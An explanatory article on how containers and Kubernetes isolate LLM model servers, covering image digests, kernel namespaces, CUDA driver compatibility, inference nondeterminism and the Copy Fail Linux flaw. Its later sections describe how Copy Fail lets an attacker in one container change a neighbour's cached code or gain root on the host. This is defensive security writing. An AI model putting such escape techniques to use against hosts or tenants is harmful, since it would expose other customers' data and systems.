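# Docker and Kubernetes for serving large language models: what containers isolate and what they share

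## How a language model is packaged in a container and run on a shared cluster

Docker is software that packages a program with the libraries and files it needs, so that it runs the same way on different Linux machines. The package, called a container image, consists of a file system and start-up settings. Docker creates containers from this image. A container is one or more processes running on the machine. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, restricts what these processes can see of the machine and limits the resources they can use. Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines. Companies that serve large language models often use Docker to package a model server, the program that loads a model's weights and answers requests, and Kubernetes to run as many copies of it as the traffic needs.

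Packaging determines which files a program starts with, while isolation limits what the program can reach once it runs. Containers isolate programs less than many users assume, because all containers on a machine normally share the same kernel. Containers that use graphics processors (GPUs) also share the GPU driver and sometimes the GPU itself. This matters little to a company that runs only its own software on its own machines, but a great deal to a provider with several tenants, meaning customers or teams whose data and code the provider must keep separate on the same infrastructure.

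### From image to running server

A build usually starts from an image someone else has published. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, describe a build for Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer for AI research. They took the official image of Ray, a program that spreads work over several machines, and added communication libraries compiled for the supercomputer's network and GPUs. They then installed PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and vLLM, an open-source model server. Ray's documentation recommends adding such packages when the application starts, but Watson and colleagues rejected this because the libraries are so large that every start would take too long, and Kubernetes might treat the containers as failed before they were ready.

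The model's weights were stored outside the image, in a separate directory mounted into the container. This makes sense because weights are large and the same server program can run many models. However, checking the image doesn't verify the weights, so an operator needs to check them separately.

Docker stores an image as a stack of layers. Each build instruction that changes files adds a layer, which holds only the differences from the one beneath it. Deleting a file in a later layer hides it but leaves it in the earlier layer, according to Docker's *Storage drivers*. If a developer copies in a password during the build and then deletes it, everyone who downloads the image still gets the password.

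Image layers are read-only, so several containers can use them at once. When Docker starts a container, it adds a thin writable layer on top. If the program changes a file that came with the image, Docker copies the file into the writable layer and changes the copy, leaving the original unchanged for other containers. Deleting the container deletes its writable layer too. Two images with a common base also share the base's layers on disk, which saves a lot of space when the base contains several gigabytes of GPU libraries. Fresh installations of Docker Engine 29 and later use a different storage system for layers, but the principle of layering is the same.

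The provider next uploads the image to a registry, a server from which other machines download images. An image has a readable name there, often with a version label. The publisher can move that label to different contents at any time, so it identifies nothing exactly. For that purpose there is the digest, a cryptographic hash of the contents. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors* defines it as follows. If *C* is the content as a string of bytes and *H* the hash function, normally SHA-256, then

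digest = "sha256:" + Encode(*H*(*C*)),

where the encoded part is 64 hexadecimal characters. A change of a single byte in *C* gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different contents with the same SHA-256 hash. One digest is enough for a whole image because it is the hash of the manifest, a short file that itself lists the digests of the start-up settings and of every layer. A machine that downloads the image can recompute each hash and reject anything that does not match.

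This protects against a registry or network that alters the image on the way. It doesn't protect against an image that was already bad, because a version of vLLM with a security hole still has a valid digest. A digest also doesn't show who built the image. The publisher has to sign the image to show that, and Docker has a setting that makes a machine run only images signed with a chosen key.

The machine that will run the server downloads the image and unpacks it into a directory. A program called a container runtime then has the kernel create a process with a restricted view of the machine, and starts the model server in it. The server reads the weights from the attached directory, loads them into GPU memory and waits for requests. To use the GPU, it needs the kernel's GPU driver, which is supplied by the host (the operating system on which the container runs), not by the image. Container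 runtimes follow a common standard. Docker, CoreOS and other companies founded the Open Container Initiative in 2015, and it now maintains specifications for the image, its distribution and the runtime, so an image built with Docker also runs under other software.

### What the kernel restricts

A running container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel restricts. Most of the restrictions come from four mechanisms that kernel developers added separately over the years, and an operator can turn on one without the others.

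Kernel namespaces determine what a process can see. A namespace wraps a machine-wide resource so that the processes inside it appear to have their own copy. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for process numbers, network devices and ports, attached file systems, user and group numbers, and the machine's name. A model server can therefore list only the processes in its own container, and its file paths lead into the container's own file system. But some resources have no namespace, such as the kernel's keyring, which stores cryptographic keys, and the date, because the time namespace covers only the clocks that count elapsed time. Docker therefore forbids containers from using the keyring or changing the date.

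Isambard-AI had a larger gap of this sort. Its fast network lets a program exchange data with another machine's memory without passing through the kernel's network code, so the usual network rules have no effect on that traffic. Watson and colleagues explain that, without changes, containers on one machine share access to the network devices that carry it. They adopted a modified driver that ties each permission to a container's network namespace. In a preliminary test, they gave a third container the identifiers of a connection between two others and tried to listen in. The attempt failed because the container was in the wrong namespace. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds both with and without the added isolation.

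Control groups measure and cap the memory, processor time and disk traffic of a group of processes, so that one container cannot bring down the machine by exhausting them. According to Docker, they play no part in preventing one container from accessing another's data. Their cap on ordinary memory also does not cover GPU memory, the scarcest resource for a model server, unless the operator adds a separate limit. NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning* describes one way to do this, with a soft and a hard limit on GPU memory for each control group.

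Traditionally, a Linux process had either all the powers of root, the administrator account, or none of them. Capabilities split those powers into pieces that can be granted separately, such as the right to load code into the kernel or to attach file systems. Docker grants a short list of capabilities and withholds the rest, so root inside a container can do much less than root on the host. However, unless the operator turns on an option that is off by default in Docker, root in the container has the same user number as root on the host. If an attacker escapes the container, the host then treats the escaped process as root.

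Seccomp (secure computing mode) limits which system calls a process may make. These are requests to the kernel, such as to open a file, send data or start another process. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and Docker's default profile blocks around 44. Some of the blocked calls would let a container restart the host or replace its kernel. Others have legitimate uses but are risky, such as the three calls of io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing whose flaws attackers could use to break out of containers. A model server needs most of the remaining calls, and an attacker can use a permitted call to exploit a flaw in the kernel code that handles it. Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* also lists this risk.

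These protections also depend on who starts the container. According to the Kubernetes documentation for version 1.36, a container runs without a seccomp filter unless its owner requests one or an administrator has enabled the default on that machine. A developer may test an image under Docker with the filter on and then deploy the same image, with the same digest, on Kubernetes without it. An operator can also start a container in privileged mode, which grants every capability and switches seccomp off. Docker's background service runs as root by default, and anyone who controls it can start a container with the host's entire file system attached. The operator must therefore keep tenants away from that service, even if their containers are tightly restricted.

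### Containers and virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor, with support from the processor, divides a physical machine into several virtual ones. Each runs a complete operating system as if it were the only one on the hardware.

Containers on a machine share its kernel, so an attacker who controls a program in one container and knows a serious kernel flaw can make the system call that triggers it and gain control of the kernel and every container on the machine. Gaining access from inside a container to the host or to other containers, against the intended limits, is called a container escape. Inside a virtual machine, the same flaw gives the attacker control of only that virtual machine's kernel. Reaching other virtual machines on the host takes a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware. *Multi-tenancy*, the Kubernetes guide to sharing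 a cluster, therefore describes containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines.

Cloud companies commonly rent out virtual machines, and their customers run containers inside them. The virtual machine is then the containers' host, and only the containers inside it share its kernel.

### Kubernetes

A Kubernetes cluster consists of machines called nodes, which run the containers, and a control plane, which manages them. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, often with just one container each, and runs all of a pod's containers on the same node. To deploy a model server, an engineer submits a description that specifies the image, the number of copies and the GPUs each copy needs. The control plane records the description in a database, and its scheduler picks a node for each pod. An agent on every node, called the kubelet, uses the container runtime to download the image and start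 the containers, and checks that they keep running. A model too big for one machine takes up several pods. Watson and colleagues ran the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two nodes with four GPUs each.

A Kubernetes namespace, which is unrelated to the kernel namespaces above, is a named group of objects in the cluster, such as all the pods of one customer. Administrators attach access and network rules to it. Two pods in different Kubernetes namespaces can run on the same node and use the same kernel. To give containers the host libraries for the fast network, the Isambard-AI team had to run them in a Kubernetes namespace with the most permissive security settings, and Watson and colleagues concede that this undermines the cluster's isolation.

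By default, the scheduler may put different tenants' containers on the same node. Administrators can reserve nodes for a single tenant, so an attacker who escapes from a container finds only that tenant's containers on the node. This improves isolation, but the Kubernetes guide warns that a skilled attacker could use the kubelet's permissions to move to other nodes. Google Cloud, which sells Kubernetes as a service, tells its users that the software "cannot guarantee perfectly secure isolation between tenants". How much isolation a provider needs depends on the tenants. Teams in one company usually trust each other to some degree, but customers of a hosting service have no reason to. For those customers, the guide mentions separate clusters, or even separate hardware, as the strongest options.

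### Two customers, four arrangements

Suppose a provider serves a model with 8 billion parameters to two customers, a hospital and a law firm. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre GPU and leaves memory free. The provider can arrange the service in four ways.

| Arrangement | Copies of the weights in GPU memory | What both customers use | What keeps them apart |
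|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model server | One | The server process and everything below it | The server's own code |
| Separate containers on one machine | Two | The kernel and its GPU driver, perhaps the GPU | The kernel, the driver and, on a shared GPU, the GPU's own protections |
| Separate virtual machines on one machine | Two | The hypervisor and the hardware, perhaps the GPU | The hypervisor and the hardware |
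| Separate machines | Two | The network and, within one cluster, the control plane | Network and access rules |

The shared server is the cheapest option because it holds the weights once and can process requests from both customers together. But the hospital's patient notes and the law firm's contracts then pass through the same process and share its KV cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. The container doesn't separate the two customers, because both are served by the process inside it. Separate containers need another 16 gigabytes of GPU memory, which leaves less for requests if both copies run on one GPU. Separate virtual machines add a second operating system. With separate physical machines, the provider pays for two GPUs even if each customer uses its GPU for only an hour a day.

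Which arrangement is good enough depends partly on what the customers want to protect. Confidentiality means that the law firm cannot read the hospital's prompts, answers or private weights. Integrity means that it cannot change them, for instance by altering the weights to make the hospital's model give wrong answers. Availability means that it cannot take the hospital's service down. Performance isolation is a related but weaker requirement that the hospital's answers should not slow down because the law firm has submitted a thousand long contracts. An arrangement can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, two containers with strict control groups may share processor time fairly and still be vulnerable to a kernel flaw that exposes all their data.

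The risk also depends on who the attacker is. Someone who only sends requests has the least access. They control the text that reaches the model server and can measure how long the answers take, but must find a flaw in the server before they can run code on the machine. A customer who supplies a model file may be able to run code more easily, because some file formats can carry code that runs when the server loads the model. A customer who supplies a whole image can run code without finding a flaw, because the provider has agreed to run the customer's program. Only the restrictions of the container, or those of a virtual machine, then separate that program from others on the same machine.

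Namespaces, control groups, capabilities and seccomp restrict the processes inside a container, but they do not restrict root on the host. Anyone with root access there can read a container's memory while the model server is running, including the prompts in it. The person or company with this access may be the provider, a cloud company from which the provider rents, or an intruder who has taken over the host.

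## The vLLM image: what a container image fixes and what it takes from the host

A container also needs files and hardware from its host to run, so the same image can behave differently on two machines. vLLM's developers publish an official image on Docker Hub, Docker's public registry, and vLLM's *Using Docker* gives a command for starting it. Much of what the command sets up comes from outside the image.

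The command lets the container use all GPUs on the machine and attaches a host directory that holds downloaded models. It passes in an access token for Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and opens a network port for requests. The `--ipc=host` option lets the container use the host's shared memory. The command ends with the name of the image, labelled "latest", and the name of the model to serve, a small one with 0.6 billion parameters.

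### What a digest covers

If the operator replaces "latest" with a digest, every machine that runs the command starts from the same files and default settings, including the same versions of vLLM, PyTorch and every other library in the image. The label "latest" does not guarantee this, because it moves to new releases. Version 0.20.0 contained 752 code changes, according to its release notes. It also moved the default image to version 13.0 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs, which needs a newer driver on the host than CUDA 12 does. With "latest", a server that had worked for months could fail to start after a restart because the host's driver was too old.

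An image digest does not cover the host's kernel, the GPU driver in that kernel, the type of GPU, the options in the start command or, usually, the model's weights. The driver for CUDA 13 normally requires Linux 4.15 or later on the host, even if the image contains a newer distribution.

The start command can override most of the image's default settings. vLLM's image runs the server as root by default, for compatibility with older set-ups, but it includes an ordinary user account that the operator can choose instead. The start command also affects isolation. The documented command for AMD GPUs turns off the seccomp filter, and the one for Intel GPUs uses privileged mode.

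Some of the code that runs is also missing from the image, because vLLM compiles parts of the model for the host's GPU at startup. It stores the result in the container, so the next container has to compile them again. An operator can save this time by keeping the compiled code on a persistent volume. Tenants should not share that volume, because anyone who can write to it may be able to change code that another tenant's server later runs.

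The type of GPU matters because developers compile GPU code for particular generations of hardware. In the forum thread *Docker image `vllm/vllm-openai:v0.9.0` doesn't work on 5090*, a user reported that the official image failed on a GeForce RTX 5090 as soon as a request arrived, with an error saying the image had no code the card could execute. The same vLLM version worked in an image the user had built for the card.

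### Pinning the weights

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up

70,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes = 140 GB.

vLLM's developers give 6.93 GB as the size of one build of their image, so the weights are about twenty times as large as the server and all its libraries. A node with a network connection of 10 gigabits per second needs almost two minutes to download them even at full speed.

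Operators therefore usually supply the weights separately, as the Isambard-AI team did, so that one image can serve many models. *EC2 Deployment*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, starts the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on four GPUs, which comes to 35 GB of weights per GPU. The server fetches the weights from Hugging Face, but it can also stream a model from Amazon's storage service directly into GPU memory.

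The operator then has to pin the weights as well as the image. On Hugging Face, a model's name alone refers to its current version, but vLLM also accepts the identifier of an exact version. An operator who does not want to depend on the website can compute a SHA-256 hash of each file, list the hashes in a manifest and sign the manifest with a private key. A separate program then checks the signature and recomputes the hashes before the server loads the model. The manifest should also cover the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, because changes to these can change the answers. A correctly signed model file can still contain harmful code if its format allows code.

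An operator can also store the weights in a container registry, where they get a digest as an image does. Kubernetes can now attach such content to a pod as an "image volume". Kubernetes (2024) introduced the feature experimentally in version 1.31 and gave AI and machine learning as the reason. It became stable in version 1.36, according to its design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024). The pod's description names the server's image and, separately, the content to attach and the directory where it should appear, as Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* explains. An operator can therefore update vLLM without changing the weights and pin each by its own digest, if the node's container runtime supports image volumes.

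However, the example in that guide uses a movable label, and the node downloads the content only if it doesn't already have a copy. Two nodes could therefore attach different weights under the same label. Kubernetes' developers are still working on a way to report which digest a node has attached. *KEP-5365* (2025) lists this as experimental in version 1.36, with a beta planned for 1.38.

### How the driver gets into the container

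Three pieces of NVIDIA software, described in NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, connect PyTorch to the GPU. PyTorch calls the CUDA runtime, a library in the image. The runtime calls the user-mode driver, a library named `libcuda.so`, which calls the kernel-mode GPU driver. The kernel-mode driver runs with full privilege in the host's kernel and controls the hardware.

The host supplies the kernel-mode driver along with its kernel. It also supplies the user-mode driver, a library whose version must match the kernel-mode driver's exactly, as NVIDIA's *Advanced Usage* explains. The library is an ordinary file, and an early approach was to put it in the image. Such an image wasn't portable because it failed with an error on any host with a different driver version, so NVIDIA's developers left the library out.

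The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a program on the host, does this each time a GPU container starts. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a design in which the container runtime creates the container, then calls the toolkit before starting the model server. The toolkit reads from the configuration which GPUs the container should get, then adds their device files and the host's driver libraries to the container's file system. The server therefore finds `libcuda.so` there as if it had come with the image. Since version 1.18, the toolkit by default generates a description of the devices and files to add when a container starts, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The toolkit needs extensive rights on the host, and a security flaw in it can lead to a container escape.

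The user-mode and kernel-mode drivers now match because both come from the host. But the CUDA runtime still comes from the image and may be older or newer than they are. NVIDIA distinguishes three cases:

| Host's driver | Does the image run? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Newer than the image's CUDA version | Yes | None |
| Older, but from the same major CUDA version | Yes, with some features missing | At least driver 525 for CUDA 12, or 580 for CUDA 13 |
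| From an older major CUDA version | Only with a compatibility package | Mainly data-centre GPUs, and only certain drivers |

The driver numbers come from NVIDIA's *Minor Version Compatibility*. One restriction in the second case affects programs that rely on the driver to translate PTX, an intermediate form of GPU code, for the particular GPU. These programs fail if the driver is older than their version of CUDA.

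The compatibility package contains a newer `libcuda.so` for use with an older kernel-mode driver. The two must normally match, and NVIDIA supports this exception only for listed combinations. A newer driver can be unsupported even when an older one is supported. NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility* lists the CUDA 13.5 package as working with drivers 535 and 580 but not 570, and the CUDA 13.0 package as working with both 535 and 570.

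### One image on two nodes

Suppose a provider runs vLLM 0.24.0, whose image contains CUDA 13.0, on two nodes with identical data-centre GPUs. Both nodes run the same image digest, but node A has driver 580 and node B has driver 570.

On node A, the toolkit adds the `libcuda.so` of driver 580 to the container. PyTorch checks which CUDA version this library supports, finds 13.0, and the server starts. On node B, the library from driver 570 supports only CUDA 12.8, so PyTorch stops with an error that the driver is too old. Neutree's *vLLM v0.24.0 reports "NVIDIA driver too old" during startup*, a help page for a platform that manages model servers, documents this failure. The error message there gives the version as 12080, CUDA's notation for 12.8.

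An image can also declare which CUDA version it needs. According to NVIDIA's *Specialized Configurations with Docker*, the container then does not start if the driver does not support that version. An operator can disable this check, but a container that does not start is easier to diagnose than a server that crashes while loading.

Neutree lists three fixes for node B. The operator can set an option that makes vLLM load the compatibility library from its own image, which affects only that server. The operator can also upgrade the toolkit to version 1.17.8 or later and configure it to give that library priority, but this may affect other GPU containers on the node. The long-term solution is to upgrade the driver to 580. All containers on node B use the same kernel-mode driver, so the provider cannot upgrade it for one tenant alone. A security fix in that driver also requires updating the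 host, and a tenant cannot get it by rebuilding an image.

The compatibility library can cause failures. In *vLLM v0.15.1 failing when deployed in AWS*, a user reported that version 0.14.1 had worked on the company's Amazon machines but versions 0.15.0 and 0.15.1 failed with error 803, which NVIDIA uses for a mismatch between driver versions. An automated reply on the forum said the cause was the image's compatibility library replacing the host's. This explanation fits the error, but none of the workarounds the user tried helped, and only a later development build of vLLM solved the problem. Version 1.20.0 of the toolkit reads version information from the library file and uses the image's copy only if it is compatible with the driver. Two hosts with the same driver can therefore load different libraries for the same image if their toolkit versions differ.

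### Shared memory and `--ipc=host`

When a model is too large for one GPU, vLLM can split each layer's calculations across several, a technique called tensor parallelism. It runs a process for each GPU, and these processes have to exchange data constantly. PyTorch uses shared memory for this, a region of ordinary memory that several processes can read and write. Docker gives a container only 64 megabytes of shared memory by default, and the server may stall if that runs out. An automated answer in the forum thread *Vllm lmcache server* attributes repeated warnings about a missing shared memory block to such a shortage and suggests 16 gigabytes or more.

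The documented command avoids the problem with `--ipc=host`, which places the container in the host's inter-process communication (IPC) namespace. The container can then use as much shared memory as the host allows. It keeps its other namespaces.

However, this option also lets the container reach the shared memory of programs on the host and of every other container started the same way. File permissions still apply, but they help little when all the servers run as root, which is the default for vLLM's image. Suppose the provider uses the documented command to start separate vLLM containers for the hospital and the law firm on one machine. An attacker who controls the law firm's container could then open the memory through which the hospital's server processes exchange data, which may include prompts.

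vLLM's developers offer `--shm-size` as an alternative. Their documentation describes both options as giving access to the host's shared memory, but `--shm-size` only enlarges the container's own, so the boundary remains. The operator has to choose a size, and if it is too small, the server can still stall or crash. The memory in use also counts towards the container's memory limit. In Kubernetes, attaching a volume held in memory has the same effect. For a machine with several tenants, choosing a size is a small price for keeping the namespace. A server on one GPU may not need either option, and AWS's guide adds `--ipc=host` only to its command for several GPUs.

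### Why identical files can give different answers

The same prompt often produces different answers even when an operator has pinned the image, the weights and the driver and turned off random sampling. With sampling off, the model uses greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).

The reason is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. They use BF16, a 16-bit number format that is common for language models. Just above 1, the next number that BF16 can represent is 1.0078125. The two orders give:

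(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 → 1.0078125

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 → 1 + 0.0027 → 1

In the first line, 0.0043 is more than half the gap, so the sum rounds up. In the second, each small number is less than half the gap, so adding it doesn't change the sum. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for each token, and the order of addition depends on the hardware. NVIDIA's libraries choose different calculation routines for different types of GPU. With several GPUs, each adds up part of a list, and the server then combines the partial sums. The order can also depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, following earlier work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, that a user can get different answers even when the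 GPU returns the same results every time for the same batch, because the user's request shares a batch with different requests each time. If the hospital and the law firm share a model server, the law firm's traffic could therefore change the wording of the hospital's answers, even if neither can see the other's data.

Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration. On another, "have" was ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Each token depends on those before it, so the rest of the answer can then differ too.

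To measure the effect, Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The effect was largest in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, on 30 problems from a mathematics competition. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, or almost three problems, and the length of its answers had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Both figures were zero in FP32. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, the standard deviations in BF16 were only 1.92 points and 119 tokens. The team did not test models with more than 70 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size in larger models.

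In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on the same problems with identical software and varied only the type of GPU, using NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100. Depending on the model and the test, the answer text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems. Even on a single type of GPU, up to 25% of the comparisons differed because the batches were composed differently.

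Long answers are more vulnerable. Cooper and colleagues estimate that if each token has a probability *p* of changing, an answer of *L* tokens changes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With *p* at one in 10,000, this is about 5% for an answer of 500 tokens and 63% for one of 10,000 tokens.

They also found a simpler cause than arithmetic. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight sent the model different prompts. This alone changed the answers to as many as 37.6% of the problems, until they held the date constant.

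An operator who needs repeatable answers, for example to replay a decision for an auditor, can run the model on one type of GPU and use routines whose results don't depend on the batch. vLLM has a mode that uses such routines. Thinking Machines Lab reported that its own version slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. Even with these routines, results can differ between types of GPU. Calculating everything in FP32 makes those differences rare too, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their LayerCast method stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

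In tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast still left differences in up to 0.51% of problems. They wrote routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the GPU, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. With these routines, only one problem across all three models and four tests still had different answers on different GPUs. They traced the difference to the attention calculation, where they had not fixed the order of addition.

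## Copy Fail: containers on one machine share a Linux kernel

A digest identifies the files in an image, but a running program usually reads them from copies in the kernel's memory, not from the disk. On 29 April 2026, the security firm Theori disclosed a flaw in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary program change those copies. The flaw, known as Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), affected almost every Linux distribution released since 2017. An attacker in one container could use it to change the code that a neighbouring container ran, or to take control of the host.

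Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, suspected that the kernel's encryption code could mishandle cached files. Lee gave this idea to Xint Code, an AI tool for finding security flaws, which found Copy Fail in a scan that took about an hour (Im, 2026, *Copy Fail*).

### One cached copy for all containers

Reading from a disk is much slower than reading from memory, so when a program first reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in an area of memory called the page cache. The kernel uses that copy for later reads and when it starts a program from that file.

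Linux has no namespace for the page cache. A container's mount namespace determines which files the container can find and under which names, but the kernel keeps only one cached copy of each underlying file. Two containers therefore get the same cached data whenever their file names lead to the same file on the host, as Im (2026) explains in a second article under the same title. Separate caches would prevent this sharing, but ten containers that use the same library would then hold ten copies of it in memory.

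Containers often have files in common because of layer sharing. A container runtime identifies layers by their hashes and stores identical ones only once per node. Im gives the example of `python:3.12-slim`, a public Python image, and `payments-api:v1`, a company's image built on top of it. Both images contain the same Python layer, so the node keeps one copy of its files on disk and one in memory.

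Sharing is normally safe because a container that changes a shared file gets its own copy in its writable layer. Copy Fail changed the file's cached data without using the kernel's ordinary code for writing files, so the kernel never made the copy.

### How a decryption request changed a file

Linux's AF_ALG interface lets ordinary programs use the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data. If the data is in a file, the kernel can pass the encryption code a reference to the cached file instead of copying the data. This saves time, and it is safe as long as the encryption code only reads from the cache.

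Several changes to the kernel, each reasonable on its own, together broke that assumption. In 2011, developers added an encryption routine for IPsec, a protocol for secure network connections. The routine used its output area as scratch space. In 2015, AF_ALG gained support for passing cached files to such routines, and a separate change made the IPsec routine write four bytes past the end of its output. This was harmless while input and output were in separate areas of memory. In 2017, an optimisation combined the two areas and left part of the cached file directly after the output, so the four extra bytes landed in the file's cached copy.

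An attacker could choose the file, the position in it and the four bytes to write, and repeat the process to make longer changes. The attacker needed only read permission for the file. The decryption failed with an error, but the change remained. Since the flaw didn't depend on exact timing, the same 732-byte script gave Theori's researchers root access on all four distributions they tried. The kernel developers fixed the flaw by separating input and output again, and noted that combining them had brought no benefit in this code.

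### Changing a neighbour's code

In Im's first scenario, the attacker controls a container built from the public Python image. Another container on the same node has stricter security settings and runs a payments program. The attacker changes the cached copy of a Python file in the image layer that both containers share. When the payments program next loads that file, it runs the attacker's code, which can then access the same data as the program.

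The attack requires both containers to be on the same node and share the layer that contains the targeted file. The target must also load the file after the change, while the changed copy is still in memory. An attacker who can create pods may be able to arrange much of this by choosing an image with the same base and asking Kubernetes to run it on the target's node. Access rules for Kubernetes namespaces don't prevent the attack, because the attacker never touches the other tenant's objects in the cluster.

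Suppose the hospital and the law firm each have a container made from the same vLLM image on one unpatched machine. An attacker who controls the law firm's container could change one of vLLM's Python files in the cache. The hospital's server has already loaded its code, so the change would have no effect until the server restarted. It could then run the changed code, which would have access to every patient note in the prompts. If both containers also read their weights from the same host directory, the attacker could change those too, even if the directory was read-only. Every four bytes of weights hold two parameters in a 16-bit format. Weights already in GPU memory would stay intact until the server loaded them again.

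An attacker had to be able to run code in a container to use Copy Fail. A customer who supplies an image can do that, but someone who only sends prompts normally cannot. This requirement is one reason the flaw's severity score was no higher than 7.8 out of 10.

### Reaching the host on Amazon and Talos Linux

Im also demonstrated a container escape on EKS, Amazon's managed Kubernetes service. The attack started from a container without special privileges and ended with a root shell on the node, which ran Bottlerocket, Amazon's minimal version of Linux for containers.

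The attack used runc, which many container runtimes call to create containers and which runs as root on the host. In 2019, researchers found that a container could overwrite runc's program file, so its developers gave each container a temporary copy. They later replaced the copies with a read-only view of the host's file so that all containers could use the same cached data. The read-only view blocked ordinary writes, but Copy Fail needed only read access to the file.

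The attacker had to wait until the host started an additional process inside the container, for example because an administrator opened a shell there. At that moment the attacker could access runc's file. The host then had to run runc again, as it does whenever it starts a pod. Neither step required the administrator to make a mistake.

Talos Linux is an operating system for Kubernetes nodes that has no shell or remote login and keeps its system files read-only. The attack on Talos described in *copy.fail* used kube-proxy, a Kubernetes component that maintains network rules on each node. On Talos, kube-proxy runs in a privileged container and calls a helper program every few seconds. If the attacker's image shared the layer containing this helper with kube-proxy's image, the attacker could change the cached helper and wait for kube-proxy to run it as root. The attacker's code could then open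 the host's disk. According to GitLab's *Talos Linux has a local privilege escalation from untrusted workloads* (2026), permission to place a pod on a worker node was enough to get root access to the host and read the node's secrets.

Sidero Labs, the company behind Talos, argued in *Exploit Fail* that Talos's design still limited the damage. Theori's published script relied on a setuid program, which runs with root's rights no matter who starts it, and Talos has none on the host. By default, Talos also keeps users' containers off the machines that run the control plane, where the most valuable secrets are. But the company conceded that every container with host-level privileges was exposed, including storage drivers and the device plugins that Kubernetes uses to assign GPUs. Monitoring tools, including those that detect attacks, often have such privileges too, so attackers can also target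 them.

### Why digests and disk scans missed the change

Normally, when a program changes a file, the kernel marks the cached data as changed and later writes it to disk. Copy Fail changed the cached data without marking it, so the file on disk, the layer's hash and the image's digest all stayed the same. A runtime checks the digest when it downloads an image, not each time a program reads a file.

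Scanners that examine images in a registry or snapshots of a disk therefore could not detect the attack. Im also puts programs that monitor files for changes in this group, but whether they belong there depends on how they read the files. A monitor that reads a file in the ordinary way on the affected machine also gets the cached copy, so it could notice a change if it ran at the right time, but a monitor that reads the disk directly could not. The same applies to a program that checks signed weights, which could catch a change made before the check but not one made between the check and loading.

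Im considers security software that examines the memory of running programs the most promising way to detect the attack. Investigators have little time to find evidence, because the changed data disappears when the kernel clears it from the cache or the machine restarts.

### Attacks in practice

Attackers have used Copy Fail. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, two days after disclosure, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to patch their systems but did not describe the attacks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) also reported active exploitation and warned of the risk to other tenants on the same host.

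In early May, Microsoft (2026) had mostly seen people testing the published script, though it expected more attacks within days. None of these organisations described a tenant reaching another's data, so the public evidence for that comes from demonstrations. Microsoft nevertheless advised operators to treat any attacker who can run code in a container as a possible intruder on the host.

### How well each defence worked

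The defences differ mainly in whether they protect other containers as well as the host.

| Defence | Protects neighbouring containers? | Protects the host? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel patch | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking AF_ALG | Yes, if the rules cover every route to it | Yes, on the same condition |
| User namespaces | No | Partly |
| Read-only host system | No | No |
| Separate kernel for each tenant | Yes | Yes |

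The patch removes the flaw, but it took time to reach users. Theori reported Copy Fail to the kernel's security team on 23 March, and developers added the fix to the main version of Linux on 1 April. Distributors then had to include it in their own kernels, and many had not done so when Theori published the script four weeks later. Operators also had to restart each node to load the new kernel. Talos users who had installed routine updates already had the fix, because versions 1.12.7 and 1.13.0 came out before the disclosure.

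Some operators could disable the affected part of the kernel instead. However, contributors to an Openwall mailing list (2026) pointed out that the usual way of disabling it does not work on some enterprise kernels, because they have it built in. They also found that several programs use it, including one for disk encryption.

Containers rarely need AF_ALG, but Docker's default seccomp profile had allowed it. Docker (2026) describes two attempts to block it. Version 29.4.2 of Docker Engine blocked the usual system call for opening an AF_ALG connection. But Linux also has an older call, meant for 32-bit programs, that handles many different network operations. Seccomp cannot filter these operations separately, so Docker's developers blocked the whole call, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs.

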